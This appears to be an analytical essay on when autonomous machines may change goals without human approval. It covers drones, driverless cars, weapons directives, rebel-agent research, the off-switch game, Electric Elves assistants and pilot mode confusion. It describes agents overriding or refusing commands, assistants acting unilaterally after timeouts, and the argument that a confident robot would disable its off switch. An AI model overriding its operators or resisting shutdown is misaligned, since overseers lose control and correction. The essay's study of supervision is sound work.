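A drone flying at 15 metres per second must start reacting about 58 metres before a boundary to avoid crossing it. It travels 15 metres during a one-second reaction time and 37.5 metres while braking at 3 metres per second squared, and its position may be off by 5 metres. At 30 metres per second, the distance is 185 metres. If someone draws the boundary along the edge of a motorway and the software reacts only at the boundary, the drone will end up over the traffic.

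Aha's group built limits of this kind into the Situated Decision Process, the control system for the disaster-relief vehicles described earlier. The operator sends goals to the Mission Manager, the part of the software that does the goal reasoning. It turns the goals it selects into a schedule of commands, which other parts of the software divide among the vehicles. On each vehicle, a finite-state automaton carries out the command. This small program has a fixed set of behaviours and fixed rules for switching between them. It confines each behaviour to the regions where it is allowed. It also checks conditions that the researchers call health sensors, such as whether there is enough fuel to reach the goal. If a condition fails, the automaton switches to a contingency behaviour, such as landing or returning to base to refuel.

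Nobody writes the automaton by hand. The designers describe the behaviour they want in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds over time, and software generates an automaton that is certain to satisfy the description. Specifications of this type have the form

φ = φₑ → φₛ

where φₑ contains the assumptions about the environment and φₛ the required behaviour of the vehicle. Each part has a starting state, rules that restrict every step, and conditions that must keep coming true without end. Two requirements for a search drone might read:

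□(low fuel → ○ heading for base)

□◇(searching the district)

The symbol □ means "at every step from now on", ○ means "at the next step" and ◇ means "now or at some later step". So the drone must head for base whenever its fuel is low, and it must always go back to searching eventually. It cannot do both unless someone refuels it, so the designers have to include refuelling in φₑ as an assumption. The software then treats the problem as a game in which the environment may make any move that φₑ allows, and the automaton must respond to each move in a way that keeps φₛ true. If no such automaton exists, the designers find out before the drone flies.

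For a supervisor, this is a considerable advantage over testing, which covers only the cases somebody thought to try. She can know which behaviours the vehicles will not switch to, even if the Mission Manager reasons about goals in ways she could never predict.

However, the guarantee depends on what the vehicle senses. Its conditions are true-or-false statements such as "there is enough fuel", and the vehicle takes their values from its own instruments. Suppose a drone needs 20% of its tank to get home and the designers set the low-fuel condition at 25%. If the gauge reads 4 points too high, the drone turns back with 21% left and gets home. If the gauge reads 8 points too high, the drone turns back with 17% left and comes down in the water, even though the automaton followed every rule. A drone with a false satellite position would cross a geographic boundary in the same way. Aha's group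 had already seen a similar failure with its underwater vehicle, when the control software lost track of the vehicle's motion and reported nothing wrong.

The arrow in the formula leaves another gap. In logic, "if φₑ then φₛ" counts as true whenever φₑ is false, so once an assumption about the environment fails, the specification no longer restricts the vehicle. If the designers assumed that fuel falls gradually and a tank ruptures, the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also covers only which behaviour the vehicle chooses, not whether it succeeds. A drone that correctly switches to "return to base" may still fail to get there against a headwind. And if the designers forgot to exclude the airspace over a hospital's helipad, the software will generate an automaton that allows flights there.

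### Two laws on who decides

Lawmakers and officials have also had to decide what a machine may do alone when it cannot carry on as planned. Germany did so for driverless cars in 2021, when it amended its Road Traffic Act to allow them in approved operating areas. Each car must have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the self-driving function and approve manoeuvres remotely. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the car can pass only by crossing a solid line, the car must stop safely, because it cannot go on without breaking a traffic rule. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. If she approves, the car drives round the lorry by itself.

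German law requires permission for the car to cross the solid line, even though crossing changes only its plan and not its goal. The car can stop without permission, although this suspends the trip and so changes its goal. The law therefore requires permission for the riskier step, whether or not the goal changes. A supervisor who listed the required permissions by goals alone would leave out crossing the solid line.

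The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires testing and training to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete an engagement within a period, an area and other limits that fit what its commander and operator intend. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or obtain more input from the operator before continuing. For example, a drone might be ordered to attack a radar station inside a certain area within half an hour, but be unable to find it because the station's crew have switched the radar off. When the half hour is up, the drone may end the attack or request more time, but it may not extend the deadline itself. If it has lost its radio link, it can only end the attack.

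Both rules let the machine stop without permission and require a person's decision before it goes on. They differ in how much the machine may decide before a person must step in. The German car needs a person's approval even to cross a line on the road. An autonomous weapon, as the directive defines it, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once someone has activated it. The choice of target is then a delegated goal, and the weapon may fire before anyone has seen that choice.

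The directive compensates by requiring approval in advance. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before they enter service. A later change to the software, the missions or the kinds of target requires a new review if it takes the weapon substantially beyond what they approved. Some weapons are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against incoming attacks and target only equipment, not people. The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles or cyber capabilities, so it would not cover an unarmed military drone searching for flood victims.

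How much human control this secures is open to dispute. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) objects that neither this version nor the previous one makes clear which level is appropriate or who determines it. It also notes that the 2023 text replaced "shall", which indicates a legal obligation, with "will", a change that a Pentagon official attributed to the department's style guide. The clause about ending an engagement is more specific than the general standard, so testers can check whether a weapon meets it, but a commander who sets a large area and a long period still leaves many decisions to the weapon.

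Limits on changing a goal must apply to whatever sets the goal, which may not be the machine that pursues it. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by two analysts at CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that the directive's definition should cover both drones and the software that picks targets and assigns them to drones. If that software can reassign targets by itself, a supervisor learns very little from the fact that a drone keeps the goal it was given.

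This wording may soon change. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the latest version. On 5 June a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. Anyone relying on the exact text should first check whether the department has replaced it.

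### Refusing or replacing a command

So far the machine has needed permission to depart from what people told it to do. Some researchers think it should sometimes refuse an order without permission. They use the term "rebel agent" for a machine that rejects, revises or protests against a goal from someone else.

*Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents* (Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues, 2018) lists reasons for building agents that can rebel against the goals they are given. The agent may have information the person lacks. For example, a warehouse robot helping someone carry a box may stop because it detects a hazard behind that person. The agent may have orders from two people and be unable to follow both. It may not have enough battery left to reach the goal, or the goal may break a standing rule, as when a drone is told to deliver to an address outside the area where it may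 fly. The goal may also require the agent to hurt someone, or every plan for reaching it in the time allowed may be dangerous.

German law already requires a self-driving car to disobey its technical supervisor if the ordered manoeuvre would endanger people, and to bring itself to a safe stop instead. This is easy to accept because the car refuses by doing less. The warehouse robot also refuses by doing less. Most of the reasons on the list likewise support stopping or objecting, but they don't show that the machine should choose something else to do.

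In a more extreme example invented by the researchers, a delivery drone comes across a serious car crash on its way to drop off a package. It abandons the delivery, forms the goal of helping, and flies the injured driver to hospital. (The researchers concede that current drones may be unable to lift a person.) Carrying the driver uses so much fuel that the drone can no longer deliver the package, so it goes home. Few people would call this the wrong choice, but the remote operator sees only that the drone has left its route, flown to a hospital and returned without making the delivery.

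Dannenhauer and colleagues accept that the ability to rebel makes an agent less predictable, and conclude that any agent with this ability must be able to explain itself. They add that an operator who knows a drone can change its goals is more likely to suspect a change whenever it does something odd. In another of their examples, the drone meets a large fire, delivers the package by a different route, and takes a short cut home over water because it is low on fuel. It has kept its goal, but its track looks as though it had picked up a second package near the fire. If the operator has to ask tens or hundreds of questions after each flight to find out whether the goal changed, she may stop using the drone.

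The first argument for obedience is that the operator may also know things the machine does not. The drone at the crash cannot tell that an ambulance is a minute away, or that the package contains blood for another patient. Its sensors may be faulty, or someone may have staged the scene to lure it away. The operator also has to answer for the results of her orders, which is hard to ask of her if the machine treats them as optional.

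A further argument for obedience is that when mistaken commands are rare, even a machine that judges single commands fairly well can be wrong most of the times it objects. Suppose 2% of an operator's commands are mistaken, and a machine spots 90% of those but also wrongly objects to 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 commands, it objects to 18 of the 20 mistaken ones and 49 of the 980 good ones, so 49 of its 67 objections, or 73%, are wrong. If it wrongly objected to only 0.5% of good commands, about 79% of its objections would be right.

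These invented numbers illustrate what the disagreement depends on. If people rarely give bad orders, a machine has to be extremely accurate before its refusals are right more often than wrong. Mistakes matter less when the machine only stops and reports, since a wrong objection causes a short delay and the operator can repeat the order. They matter much more when the machine replaces the goal and acts on the new one before anyone can object. The case for letting many machines refuse is therefore good, but the case for letting them substitute their own goals is much weaker, except when waiting would be worse. Whether a machine should ask instead depends on how much trouble the question would cause and how much difference the answer could make.

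### An experiment with a disobedient robot

Experiments can help show whether people would put up with a machine that overrules them. In *Dynamic Robot Autonomy* (2009), Schermerhorn and Scheutz had ten students work with a robot that sometimes ignored their commands for the good of the team.

Each student played the leader of a team exploring a planet. The student had to find boxes that stood for rock formations and solve the two-digit multiplication problem printed inside each one. Meanwhile, the robot had to find a spot with good reception and send the results to a spacecraft. If it sent nothing within four minutes, the mission failed. The students gave the robot spoken commands and watched it on a large screen. They believed the robot was in another room just like theirs, but it was a simulation. A hidden assistant typed in what they said, so that nobody would mistake faulty speech recognition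 for disobedience.

Every student did three runs with each of two versions of the robot, and the researchers varied which version came first. One version only followed commands. The other had three goals (obeying commands, finding a good spot and transmitting the data) and acted on the one with the highest priority, which it calculated as

priority = importance × urgency

Importance is the goal's benefit minus its costs. For obeying commands this was 1,800 − 600 = 1,200, with a constant urgency of 0.5, so its priority stayed at 600. For transmitting, importance was 1,800 − 200 = 1,600, and urgency rose steadily from 0 to 0.46 over the 240-second run. Transmitting overtook obeying just after 195 seconds, when its urgency reached 600/1,600, or 0.375. The robot reportedly began looking for a spot by itself after 150 seconds, though the published settings for that goal give about 190, so one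 of them may be a misprint. In the last 90 seconds, the robot might refuse a command that conflicted with what it was doing. It announced the change of goal and gave a reason when it refused, such as that it could not stop because it was still looking for a place to transmit.

| Average per student | Robot with its own goals | Robot that only obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Successful transmissions (out of 3) | 2.6 | 0.8 |
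| Measurements completed | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Measurements correct | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Commands given | 54.4 | 79.9 |
| "Was helpful" (1 to 9) | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| "Acted like a member of the team" (1 to 9) | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| "Appeared to disobey my commands" (1 to 9) | 4.6 | 4.7 |

The gain in transmissions and the drop in commands are both large and statistically clear. The gain in correct measurements is much less certain. The researchers call it marginally significant (p = 0.08), but their figures imply a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.17.

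Nine of the ten students gave commands that the robot refused. Surprisingly, they still rated it, on average, no more disobedient than the version that always obeyed. Schermerhorn and Scheutz conclude that people accept a robot's independent decisions, and even prefer them, when the team benefits.

The experiment supports that only for a rather favourable case. The robot set aside an order so that it could save the mission the student had been told to complete, which served the student's own higher goal, and it explained itself immediately. It also took over work that the students otherwise had to direct step by step, during a task that was deliberately hard to finish. They may have liked the help and barely noticed the refusals. The experiment did not include a robot that searched and transmitted by itself but gave way whenever a student objected, which would have separated the effect of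 the help from that of the refusals.

The students were also inexperienced, the robot was not physically present, and a refusal had almost no consequences for them. Schermerhorn and Scheutz suspected that people might be less relaxed about disobedience from a robot in the same room. None of the students in the 2009 study had to work with a robot that wrongly overruled them. The researchers planned to study what they called "incompetent autonomy", in which the robot's own decisions would harm the team.

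## When a machine should ask before changing its goal

Asking the supervisor takes time and attention, so a question is worthwhile only if her answer might change what the machine does. In decision theory terms, let U be the benefit of switching to a new goal instead of keeping the old one. The machine doesn't know U, but it can estimate the possible values and their probabilities. If it decides alone, it switches when the probability-weighted average of those values, E[U], is positive, and otherwise keeps the old goal. Its expected benefit is therefore max(E[U], 0), the larger of E[U] and 0. If it asks a supervisor who knows U, she approves the switch when U is positive and rejects it when U is negative. The expected benefit is then E[max(U, 0)] − c, where c is the loss from the delay and the use of her attention.

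### What an answer is worth

A drone searching a flooded district picks up a faint distress call from the far side of it. There is an 80% chance that the call is genuine, in which case following it is worth 10 more than carrying on with the search. There is a 20% chance that it is a stray signal, and then the drone loses 30 by abandoning people it was about to find. The expected values are

deciding alone: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

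asking: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − c = 8 − c

So the drone should ask if asking loses less than 6, because the operator's veto prevents an expected loss of 6 (a 20% chance of losing 30).

The value of the question changes with the drone's confidence. In the table, the gains are over deciding alone, before subtracting c.

| Chance the call is genuine | Value of deciding alone | Gain from asking a perfect judge | Gain if the judge errs 10% of the time |
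|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| 95% | 8 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 6 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 75% | 0 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | −1.8 |

An answer is most useful when the drone's confidence is 75%, because it then has no reason to prefer either goal. If asking reduces the payoff by 3, the drone should ask a perfect judge whenever its confidence is between 30% and 90%. It should keep searching below that range and follow the call above it. A supervisor could set such a range before launch, but it works only if the drone's confidence is accurate. If the drone puts the chance at 95% when it is really 80%, it will not ask, because it expects the answer to add only 1.5, less than the 3 lost by asking. It then misses an expected net gain of 3 each time.

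Operators also make mistakes. If the operator gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the call is genuine or not, asking yields

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 30 − c = 8 − 14e − c

At c = 3, asking beats deciding alone, which yields 2, only if e is below 3/14, or about 0.21. Of the 14 in the denominator, 8 comes from wrong refusals and 6 from wrong approvals. Wrong refusals contribute more because genuine calls are four times as common, even though a single wrong approval does three times the damage.

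Even if asking has no downside, it doesn't help when the operator errs more than about 43% of the time. At that error rate, her "no" lowers the chance that the call is genuine from 80% to 75%, which is the break-even point for following it. If she errs more often, the drone would do better to follow the call whatever she answers.

The cost c depends heavily on what the machine does while it waits, and other people may have to bear it. In early 2026 a confused driverless Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), a police officer got in and drove the car out of the way. A designer who thinks only of the car and its passenger would underestimate the cost of stopping to wait for help in a case like this. The cost also rises when one person has to answer several machines.

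But a well-timed pause can spare the supervisor's attention. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) had 11 students keep a cursor on a moving ball while supervising a simulated robot that collected objects from shelves. When the robot asked for help, it stopped until the student took over with a joystick. A model fitted to the results mostly predicted better tracking when the robot asked for help than when it worked alone, presumably because students could finish with the ball before taking over. The students' trust in the robot averaged 7.0 on an 11-point scale after a request, compared with 7.4 after it succeeded alone and 6.6 after it failed. In the fitted model, requests raised trust. The sample is tiny, but the results give some reason to doubt that people always resent the interruption.

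### The off-switch game

With c set to zero, the drone's calculation is also the core of a well-known argument about whether a machine would let people turn it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot three options. It can act immediately and bypass the person in charge, announce the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. The action is worth U to her and switching off is worth 0. She knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over U, but it aims to get her the highest value. The drone faces the same decision, with "keep the old goal" in place of "off".

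When the person always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than its other options, and it is strictly better if the action could be either good or bad for her. She allows the action if it would be good for her and presses the switch if it would be bad, so the robot loses nothing by being switched off, judged by her standards, which are also its own. This holds even when the robot is almost sure that the action is good. A robot with a fixed objective that it takes to be correct has a reason to disable the switch, unless the person never errs, because it cannot achieve the objective while it is off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recommend building machines that are uncertain about what people want.

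The result depends on her decision being related to U. If lightning were as likely to switch off a helpful robot as a harmful one, waiting for it would tell the robot nothing. To cover the ground between lightning and a perfect judge, the researchers model a person who allows an action of value U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

(Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.) Her decisions become more random as β increases. At β = 10, she would wrongly stop the drone from following 27% of genuine calls, but would wrongly let it follow only 5% of stray signals. Asking her is worth about 5.6 before accounting for the drawbacks of asking, still well above 2, because she makes most of her mistakes where less is at stake. Real supervisors' mistakes may not follow this pattern. Someone who approves requests out of habit will make serious mistakes as readily as minor ones.

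If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how fast the chance of approval rises with U, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow the true value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the overrides came at random. When Δ is negative, the robot does better not to wait. The researchers give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and her judgment is poor.

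*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance. A robot that is too sure of its task, and knows the person to be irrational, has less reason to let her stop it. A robot that is too unsure will keep deferring and be of little use. The paper also notes that the formula for Δ assumes a bell curve. Changes of goal often don't fit that assumption, because they combine a likely modest gain with a small risk of a severe loss, as in the drone's case. The general argument still applies to them, but the formula does not.

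The game leaves out several things a supervisor has to deal with. The robot loses nothing by asking, which is why a perfect judge is always worth consulting. The robot makes only one decision, and switching off is always worth exactly 0, though a car that switches itself off on a motorway may do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had another source, it might have reason to disable the switch, learn about U elsewhere, and then choose for itself.

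The assumption that she knows U is perhaps the most important one for supervision. It is reasonable for questions about what she wants, such as whether a passenger would rather miss a flight than run the battery flat. It is much less reasonable for questions about what is happening around the machine, because a distant supervisor may see only what the machine's cameras send her.

### How much weight to give an order

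After a machine asks, it still has to decide what to do with the answer. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analyse a closely related problem in which a person gives orders and the robot may disobey. In their model, the person and the robot share an objective that only the person knows. The robot can learn about it from her orders, but she sometimes gives the wrong one. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features, such as speed and fuel use, and the robot has to infer the weights.

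"Should Robots Be Obedient?" compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to estimate what the person wants and then does whatever is best by that estimate. If the second robot's model is correct and it makes the best use of the evidence, it does at least as well on average as the obedient one. It does strictly better whenever the person's orders are imperfect, but only by disobeying some of them. The worse the orders, the more it eventually gains, although it learns more slowly because they are poorer evidence. In the long run it obeys the person only when she is right. A supervisor would see the robot follow most orders at first and fewer as it learns, so its early obedience would be a poor guide to its later behaviour.

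This changes if the robot's model is wrong. An operator might order a drone to detour around a hospital to spare the patients the noise. If the drone's model covers only fuel and time, the detour looks worse on both counts, so the drone treats her order as a mistake. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacked some of the features people cared about was less obedient than it should have been, and could perform worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made a robot more obedient and did no lasting harm. They conclude that including too many features in the model is far safer than including too few.

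The drone example shows how easily confidence can lead a machine to disobey. If the drone is 95% sure that the distress call is genuine, it should ignore a "no" from an operator who errs more than about 14% of the time. This conclusion holds if the 95% estimate is sound. But the drone may be that confident because its model omits something, and the operator may be refusing because of what the model omits.

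Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to check its own model. For a trial period, the robot obeys every order and works out what it would have done if each order had been the first it received. The estimation method they favour should almost always agree with a first order, because it presumes that the person is right. Frequent disagreement therefore suggests that the model is missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, a robot with this check did better than one without it when the model was missing features, and just as well when it was not.

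Some of the model's simplifications favour disobedience. The model treats each decision as independent, so an early mistake cannot ruin later ones, as a drone crash would. It also treats the person's errors as random noise around a sound judgment, whereas real people also repeat the same mistake or act on false beliefs, as the researchers acknowledge. And there is no shared objective to infer when a car's passenger and its operating company want different things. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now.

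That advice is easier to accept for refusals than for approvals. A machine whose supervisor wrongly refuses a change of goal usually continues with a goal that somebody has already approved, but a wrong approval starts it on a new one. If the machine has evidence against the change, it could at least check again before starting.

### Asking, waiting and then acting

In both analyses the person always responds. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) studied what a machine should do when the person may not respond. Their research group at the University of Southern California used software assistants called the Electric Elves in its daily work. Each researcher had an assistant, named Friday, that could reschedule meetings, order meals and volunteer its user to give talks. It learned from its user's past choices what to decide and when to ask.

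At first, an assistant that had asked its user a question waited indefinitely for an answer. Colleagues sat in meetings while an assistant waited for its absent user to say whether he was coming. The developers then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided by itself. This worked better overall but led to some dramatic failures. Pynadath's assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Tambe's generalised too far from its training examples and cancelled a meeting with the division director. It also volunteered Tambe for a presentation that he did not want to give. Another assistant postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

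Scerri and colleagues concluded that the assistant should plan a whole sequence of steps in advance. They write H for handing the decision to the human, A for the assistant's own decision, and D for a step that buys time, such as postponing the meeting. H(5)A means "ask, wait up to five minutes, then decide alone". The version that cancelled the weekly meeting already followed H(5)A, but they added a way to calculate whether five minutes was the right limit, whether the assistant could be trusted with the final step, and whether it should buy time first.

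The calculation uses the quality of each party's decision, the chance that a person will have replied by a given time, the cost of waiting, and the price and benefit of buying time. For a strategy of asking and then acting at time T, the expected value is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + [Q_A(T) − W(T)] × ∫_T^∞ P(t) dt

P(t) describes how likely the person is to reply at time t, and W(t) is how much is lost by waiting until then. Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the person's and the assistant's decisions. The first part covers cases where the person replies in time, and the second covers cases where she doesn't.

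For the drone with the distress call, the operator's decision is worth 8 and its own is worth 2, so a reply from her would add 6. If she has a 25% chance of replying in any minute, waiting one more minute is worth 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. The drone should keep waiting as long as each minute of delay reduces the value of the outcome by less than that. Suppose the reduction is 0.5 a minute for the first five minutes and 3 a minute afterwards, because a storm is closing in. The best strategy is then H(5)A, which means waiting up to five minutes for a reply and then deciding alone. It yields about 5.1, compared with 2 for deciding immediately and 3.6 for waiting until she replies, however long that takes.

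Buying time can improve on this. If the drone can move to a sheltered spot for a one-time loss of 1, and so keep the loss at 0.5 a minute for another five minutes, the expected value rises to about 5.5. But the same reasoning would also justify a second move after ten minutes and a third after fifteen, which is close to how a meeting gets postponed 50 times. One thing it leaves out is the growing annoyance to everyone else. The assistant could also learn from the lack of a reply. Suppose there was initially a 10% chance that the operator would never see the message. After five minutes without a reply that chance is 32%, and after ten minutes it is 66%. By then another minute of waiting is worth only about 0.5, so the drone should stop buying time.

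On the pilots' authority scale, a machine that follows H(5)A starts at level 3, where it needs permission, and moves after five minutes to level 4, where it may act unless stopped. Eventually, it will make the decision it was least fit to make. What it does at level 4 should therefore be easy for others to undo. An assistant that had postponed the weekly meeting to the afternoon would have irritated people somewhat, but they could still have met.

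The later Electric Elves chose their strategies by this kind of calculation and made many thousands of decisions over several months. Scerri and colleagues, who were judging their own system in their own office, say that the decisions were consistently sensible and that the assistants often passed a decision back and forth several times when a user did not respond. In separate experiments, assistants decided alone more often when the penalty for getting more time was very low or very high, and relied on people most when it was in between. Users also wanted firm guarantees, so the developers let them forbid or require particular actions regardless of the calculation's result.

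### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a driverless car in Austin asked a sensible question, got a wrong answer and acted on it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Just before eight in the morning, in clear daylight, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The driverless car, an empty Waymo coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop, as Texas law requires. Three vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.

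The stopped car contacted remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice while it keeps driving itself. The car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle passed in the eastbound lane to the car's right, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

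The car asked whether a constraint applied, and the answer released it from the constraint, but its goal did not change. The same calculation applies here, using invented values. Driving on gains 1 if the signals are off, since the car saves a little time, and loses 1,000 if they are on, since a child may be crossing. The car should then drive on only if the chance that they are on is below about 1 in 1,000. If the car starts at 50% and agents answer such questions wrongly 1% of the time, a "no" lowers the chance to 1%, which is still ten times too high. A second "no" from an independent agent would lower it to about 1 in 9,800, but two agents looking at the same poor picture are not independent. With no passenger aboard, the car could probably have waited for the bus to fold in its arms without losing much.

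Nobody outside the investigation knows why the agent said no. The NTSB has not published what the agent saw, how long they had to decide, or which other replies were available, and its account does not explain how the car weighed the answer against its own sensor readings. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, warned against getting ahead of the board's analysis and expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* put it at 12 to 14 months. Either estimate means the report is not due before 2027. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is also looking at Waymo's school-bus violations, some of which led to a software recall in December 2025. In those cases, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars drove on because their software had judged that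 the cars were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. More violations followed the recall, and NHTSA has since opened a query into their cause, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

We don't claim to know the cause, but a question like this could produce a wrong answer. The prompt combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. An agent who is unsure about either may say no, and that answer doesn't show which one the agent doubted. If the only choices are yes and no, an agent who cannot see properly has to guess. Changing the prompt to "Are the stop arms out?" and adding "I can't tell" as a reply would distinguish agents who don't know from those who judge the road to be clear. The car could then stay where it is when the reply is "I can't tell".

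What the agent can see matters as much as how the question is worded. Flashing lights can look dark in a still image or a jerky video. The arms were on the side of the bus nearest the car, but the three overtaking vehicles passed between the bus and the car and may have briefly blocked the camera. An agent who sees a few seconds of video from one angle may have less information about the scene than the car's software. Asking is then no longer worthwhile, because it depends on the person having information the machine lacks.

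Four vehicles had passed the bus by the time the agent replied. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, reports that several had passed before the prompt, but the NTSB's account doesn't make clear whether the first three passed before or after it. Someone who saw traffic passing a bus could reasonably conclude that its signals were off, because most drivers stop when they are on. But drivers also copy each other, so four passing vehicles are much weaker evidence than four independent judgments. It is not known whether the agent saw the vehicles or considered them.

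The car could also have checked its cameras again before it moved. The arms stayed out the whole time, so if its software could recognise them, it had evidence against the answer until it drove past. A rule that the car must stay stopped when its cameras contradict a "no" would have kept it there, but the car could then block the road whenever the cameras are wrong.

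## How supervisors notice a change of goal and step in

When a machine changes its goal without approval, its supervisor has to notice the change herself, and she may miss it. Airline pilots provide some of the best evidence, because they have supervised software that changes its own targets since the 1980s. An airliner's flight management system can fly most of a route by itself. It works in modes, each of which sets what the autopilot maintains, such as a rate of climb, an airspeed or an altitude. A typical airliner has about 25 modes, according to Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World (2008). Pilots can select modes, but the system also switches modes without a command when it reaches a target or to keep the aircraft within safe limits.

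### Changes the pilots missed

If a pilot sets a Boeing 737-300 to climb at a fixed rate and the aircraft starts to lose speed, the automatic flight system stops holding the rate of climb and holds a safe airspeed instead. This goal revision is usually sensible, but it can change the rate of climb dramatically when nobody in the cockpit has touched anything.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, collected pilots' accounts of such surprises. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 (15%) replied. About two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% said it had modes or features they didn't understand. The pilots described 28 cases in which the system had changed mode without a command, most often the switch from climb rate to airspeed. The survey can't show how common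 these surprises were, since pilots who had experienced one may have been more likely to reply.

A change that fails to happen can be just as confusing. On one flight, air traffic control told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, but the crew did not enter the new cruising altitude into the system. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have started descending, it flew on level and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. The pilots eventually worked out the reason and started the descent. The system then took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

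Sarter and Woods also put 20 airline pilots through an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft and six were finishing their training. The researchers built awkward events into the flight and asked questions during quiet moments. Only five pilots could predict both important mode indications during take-off. Near the end, the researchers cut the signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, which made several symbols vanish from the main display. Some pilots took minutes to notice, although they were looking at that display. In the same way, a supervisor could easily miss a goal that drops off a drone's task list.

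Many of the questions were about hypothetical events, so some pilots might have done better or worse in a real emergency than their answers suggest. Sarter and Woods found, for example, that some pilots could recite how a mode worked but didn't apply that knowledge when they needed it.

A supervisor can cause a change of goal without meaning to. According to Sarter and Woods, this contributed to a crash at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, so his entry also switched the system to a descent mode in which the engines idle and altitude limits the crew programmed earlier do not apply. The crew discovered the mode change ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to save them.

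### Looking without understanding

One remedy is to make pilots check the mode display more often. In a survey of 276 pilots at a US airline, published by AeroSafety World (2010), only 20% said they checked the mode at least 86% of the time after an interruption, and 13% said they did so no more than 15% of the time. Pilots' attention also wanders while they are monitoring. In an experiment described by Leachman, pilots missed a quarter of the altitude crossings they had to watch for and reported unrelated thoughts up to half of the time.

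Supervisors can see that a machine is in the wrong mode and still fail to act. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design of an eye-tracking study in which 20 pilots from two US airlines flew a simulated Boeing 747-400 from San Francisco to Los Angeles. During the cruise, the researchers put the aircraft into a mode in which it would not start its descent at the planned point. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that four pilots made sure they had the right mode before that point. Nine of the other 16 looked directly at the wrong mode and did nothing. Many of those whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised.

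The four pilots who fixed the problem had probably also looked at the display. If so, 13 pilots saw the wrong mode and fewer than a third of them acted. A brighter display could have helped only the seven who apparently never looked. If all seven had looked and then acted at the same rate as the rest, about six of the 20 pilots would have caught the error instead of four. Most of the failures came after the pilot had seen the information. The display named the mode, and the pilot had to work out that the aircraft would therefore stay at its cruising altitude.

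### Goal, reasons and forecast

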